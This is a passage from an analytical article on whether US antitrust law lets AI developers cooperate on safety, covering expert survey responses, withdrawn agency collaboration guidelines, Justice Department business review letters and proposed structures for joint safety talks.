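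However, the plaintiffs attacked an alleged slowdown, and the companies made it easy for them by discussing a slowdown in public. The suit is therefore not evidence that joint testing or incident reports lead to liability. The most direct lesson for a legal department is to keep statements about the pace of development separate from joint safety work, which a company can do without action by Congress.

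OpenAI's conduct also weakens the claim that developers can't cooperate without a waiver. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes, which offer different degrees of protection and oversight, give the companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. He is right about most research and testing, but the only existing route for a release hold is a section 708 agreement, which no agency has offered to sponsor.

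The strongest argument for an exemption is that agency guidance does not bind subscribers, business customers, rivals or state attorneys general, so a company that relied on it could still owe treble damages.

### What antitrust experts told the Chamber of Commerce

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts about the hardest case, in which competitors agree that safety requires them to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. It asked whether existing law is enough or the companies need an exemption or guidance, and published the answers on November 17 in *AI & Antitrust: The Bounds of Safety Cooperation* (2026).

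Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies, according to the Chamber's summary. The summary quotes selected answers without names. The survey's arguments are useful, but because the Chamber chose the experts and did not report how many replied, it is weak evidence of how common each opinion is among antitrust lawyers.

Several answers repeat objections that critics make elsewhere. One expert warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another expected any exemption from Congress to be incoherent and added, "I only wish I had more confidence that today's antitrust agencies would perform better." One opponent of an exemption conceded that legal risk might deter useful cooperation but thought a standards organization could handle safety under current law. Another would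 avoid the problem by regulating developers in advance. Only one of the experts the Chamber quotes was open to an exemption, and that expert would also have accepted guidance.

The most interesting disagreement was over whether the rule of reason can already distinguish real safety cooperation from a cartel. Some respondents thought it could. One replied that this invites agencies and courts to weigh safety benefits against harm to competition, which the Supreme Court arguably forbade in *Professional Engineers*. The objection is sound for a costly slowdown, but courts can uphold joint testing without this weighing because it does little harm to competition.

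The same expert favored guidance partly because the agencies can easily change or withdraw it. That flexibility suits a new technology, but companies may not want to rely on a document that the next administration can cancel, since they have recently seen that happen.

### Guidelines that no longer exist

In April 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on collaboration among competitors. The guidelines explained how officials would separate agreements to condemn immediately from those that need a full analysis, and gave examples of safeguards, such as keeping sensitive data away from marketing staff. A company could use the guidelines to design a joint project without asking permission.

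The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they were out of date, and offered no replacement. The FTC voted 3 to 2 to withdraw them. Ferguson, then a commissioner, voted against the withdrawal, so his suspicion of an AI exemption does not mean that he opposes guidance on cooperation.

The comment period on new guidance closed on April 24, 2026, but the agencies do not appear to have published a draft by December 5. In mid-November, the Chamber's experts were still discussing guidance as something the agencies should provide. Developers have therefore gone almost two years without general guidelines, during which some began testing one another's models.

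New guidelines could help most with activities that are probably already lawful. For example, the agencies could state that they would not normally challenge competitors for exchanging reports of dangerous model behavior, provided the reports omit prices, customers and launch dates and go only to safety staff. A startup could follow that rule without hiring a specialist. A judge in a private suit might find the agencies' reasoning persuasive but would not have to follow it.

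Guidelines would do much less to protect a release hold. Because the agencies choose their own cases, they could announce that they would not sue over a short hold, but customers could still sue. Officials may also not want to announce such a policy while they are comparing an exemption to digging a moat.

### Business review letters

A consortium can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter about its plan. The companies must supply documents and a description of the plan, and the department may decline to take a position. The FTC offers advisory opinions for a similar purpose. Several of the Chamber's experts thought these procedures suited AI safety well, and one asked for "prompt (!) responses".

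The milder forms of cooperation have good precedents. In October 2014 the Justice Department cleared a plan by CyberPoint, a security company, for a service that would let members exchange reports of cyberattacks. A system for exchanging reports of dangerous AI behavior could follow that model, although those reports may reveal more about a developer's products.

The government can also complete the procedure quickly when it wants to. In March 2020 the two agencies promised to answer questions about COVID-19 projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information. The Justice Department issued a letter to five distributors of medical supplies on April 4, months before FEMA completed its voluntary agreement. Ordinary reviews often take months, and the department completed none in fiscal years 2022 to 2024, so an AI developer that needed to discuss a dangerous model could not count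 on an answer before the model was obsolete.

The letters have several other limits:

- They cover only proposed conduct, so the defendants in *Buist* could not get one for work they had already begun.
- They describe the department's intentions at the time, and it can change its mind, though by its own account it has never prosecuted a company that fully disclosed its plan and received a favorable letter.
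- The department normally publishes the request and its reply, which may deter companies from describing a security flaw in detail. They can ask it to withhold sensitive information.
- Courts, private plaintiffs and state attorneys general are free to disagree with them.

A consortium could deal with the delay by submitting a general plan for joint testing before it finds a problem. The letter would cover later tests of the same kind, so the members would not need a new one for every model. Asking for a letter on an open-ended release hold would probably not be worthwhile, because the department might refuse to clear it, leaving a public record of a plan that the government considered illegal.

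Companies can also cooperate without a new law by holding structured talks. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Washington Monthly), Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. The precautions that won clearance for the four pump manufacturers in 1985 are a good precedent for the general idea.

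A sensible structure for an AI consortium would limit the agenda to named risks and attendance to safety staff. An antitrust lawyer would attend the meetings, and the agencies could inspect the minutes. Each company would decide separately what to do with what it learned. If a test showed that one model could attack a water plant, the other companies could check their own models for the same ability that afternoon, but they could not promise one another to keep those models off the market.
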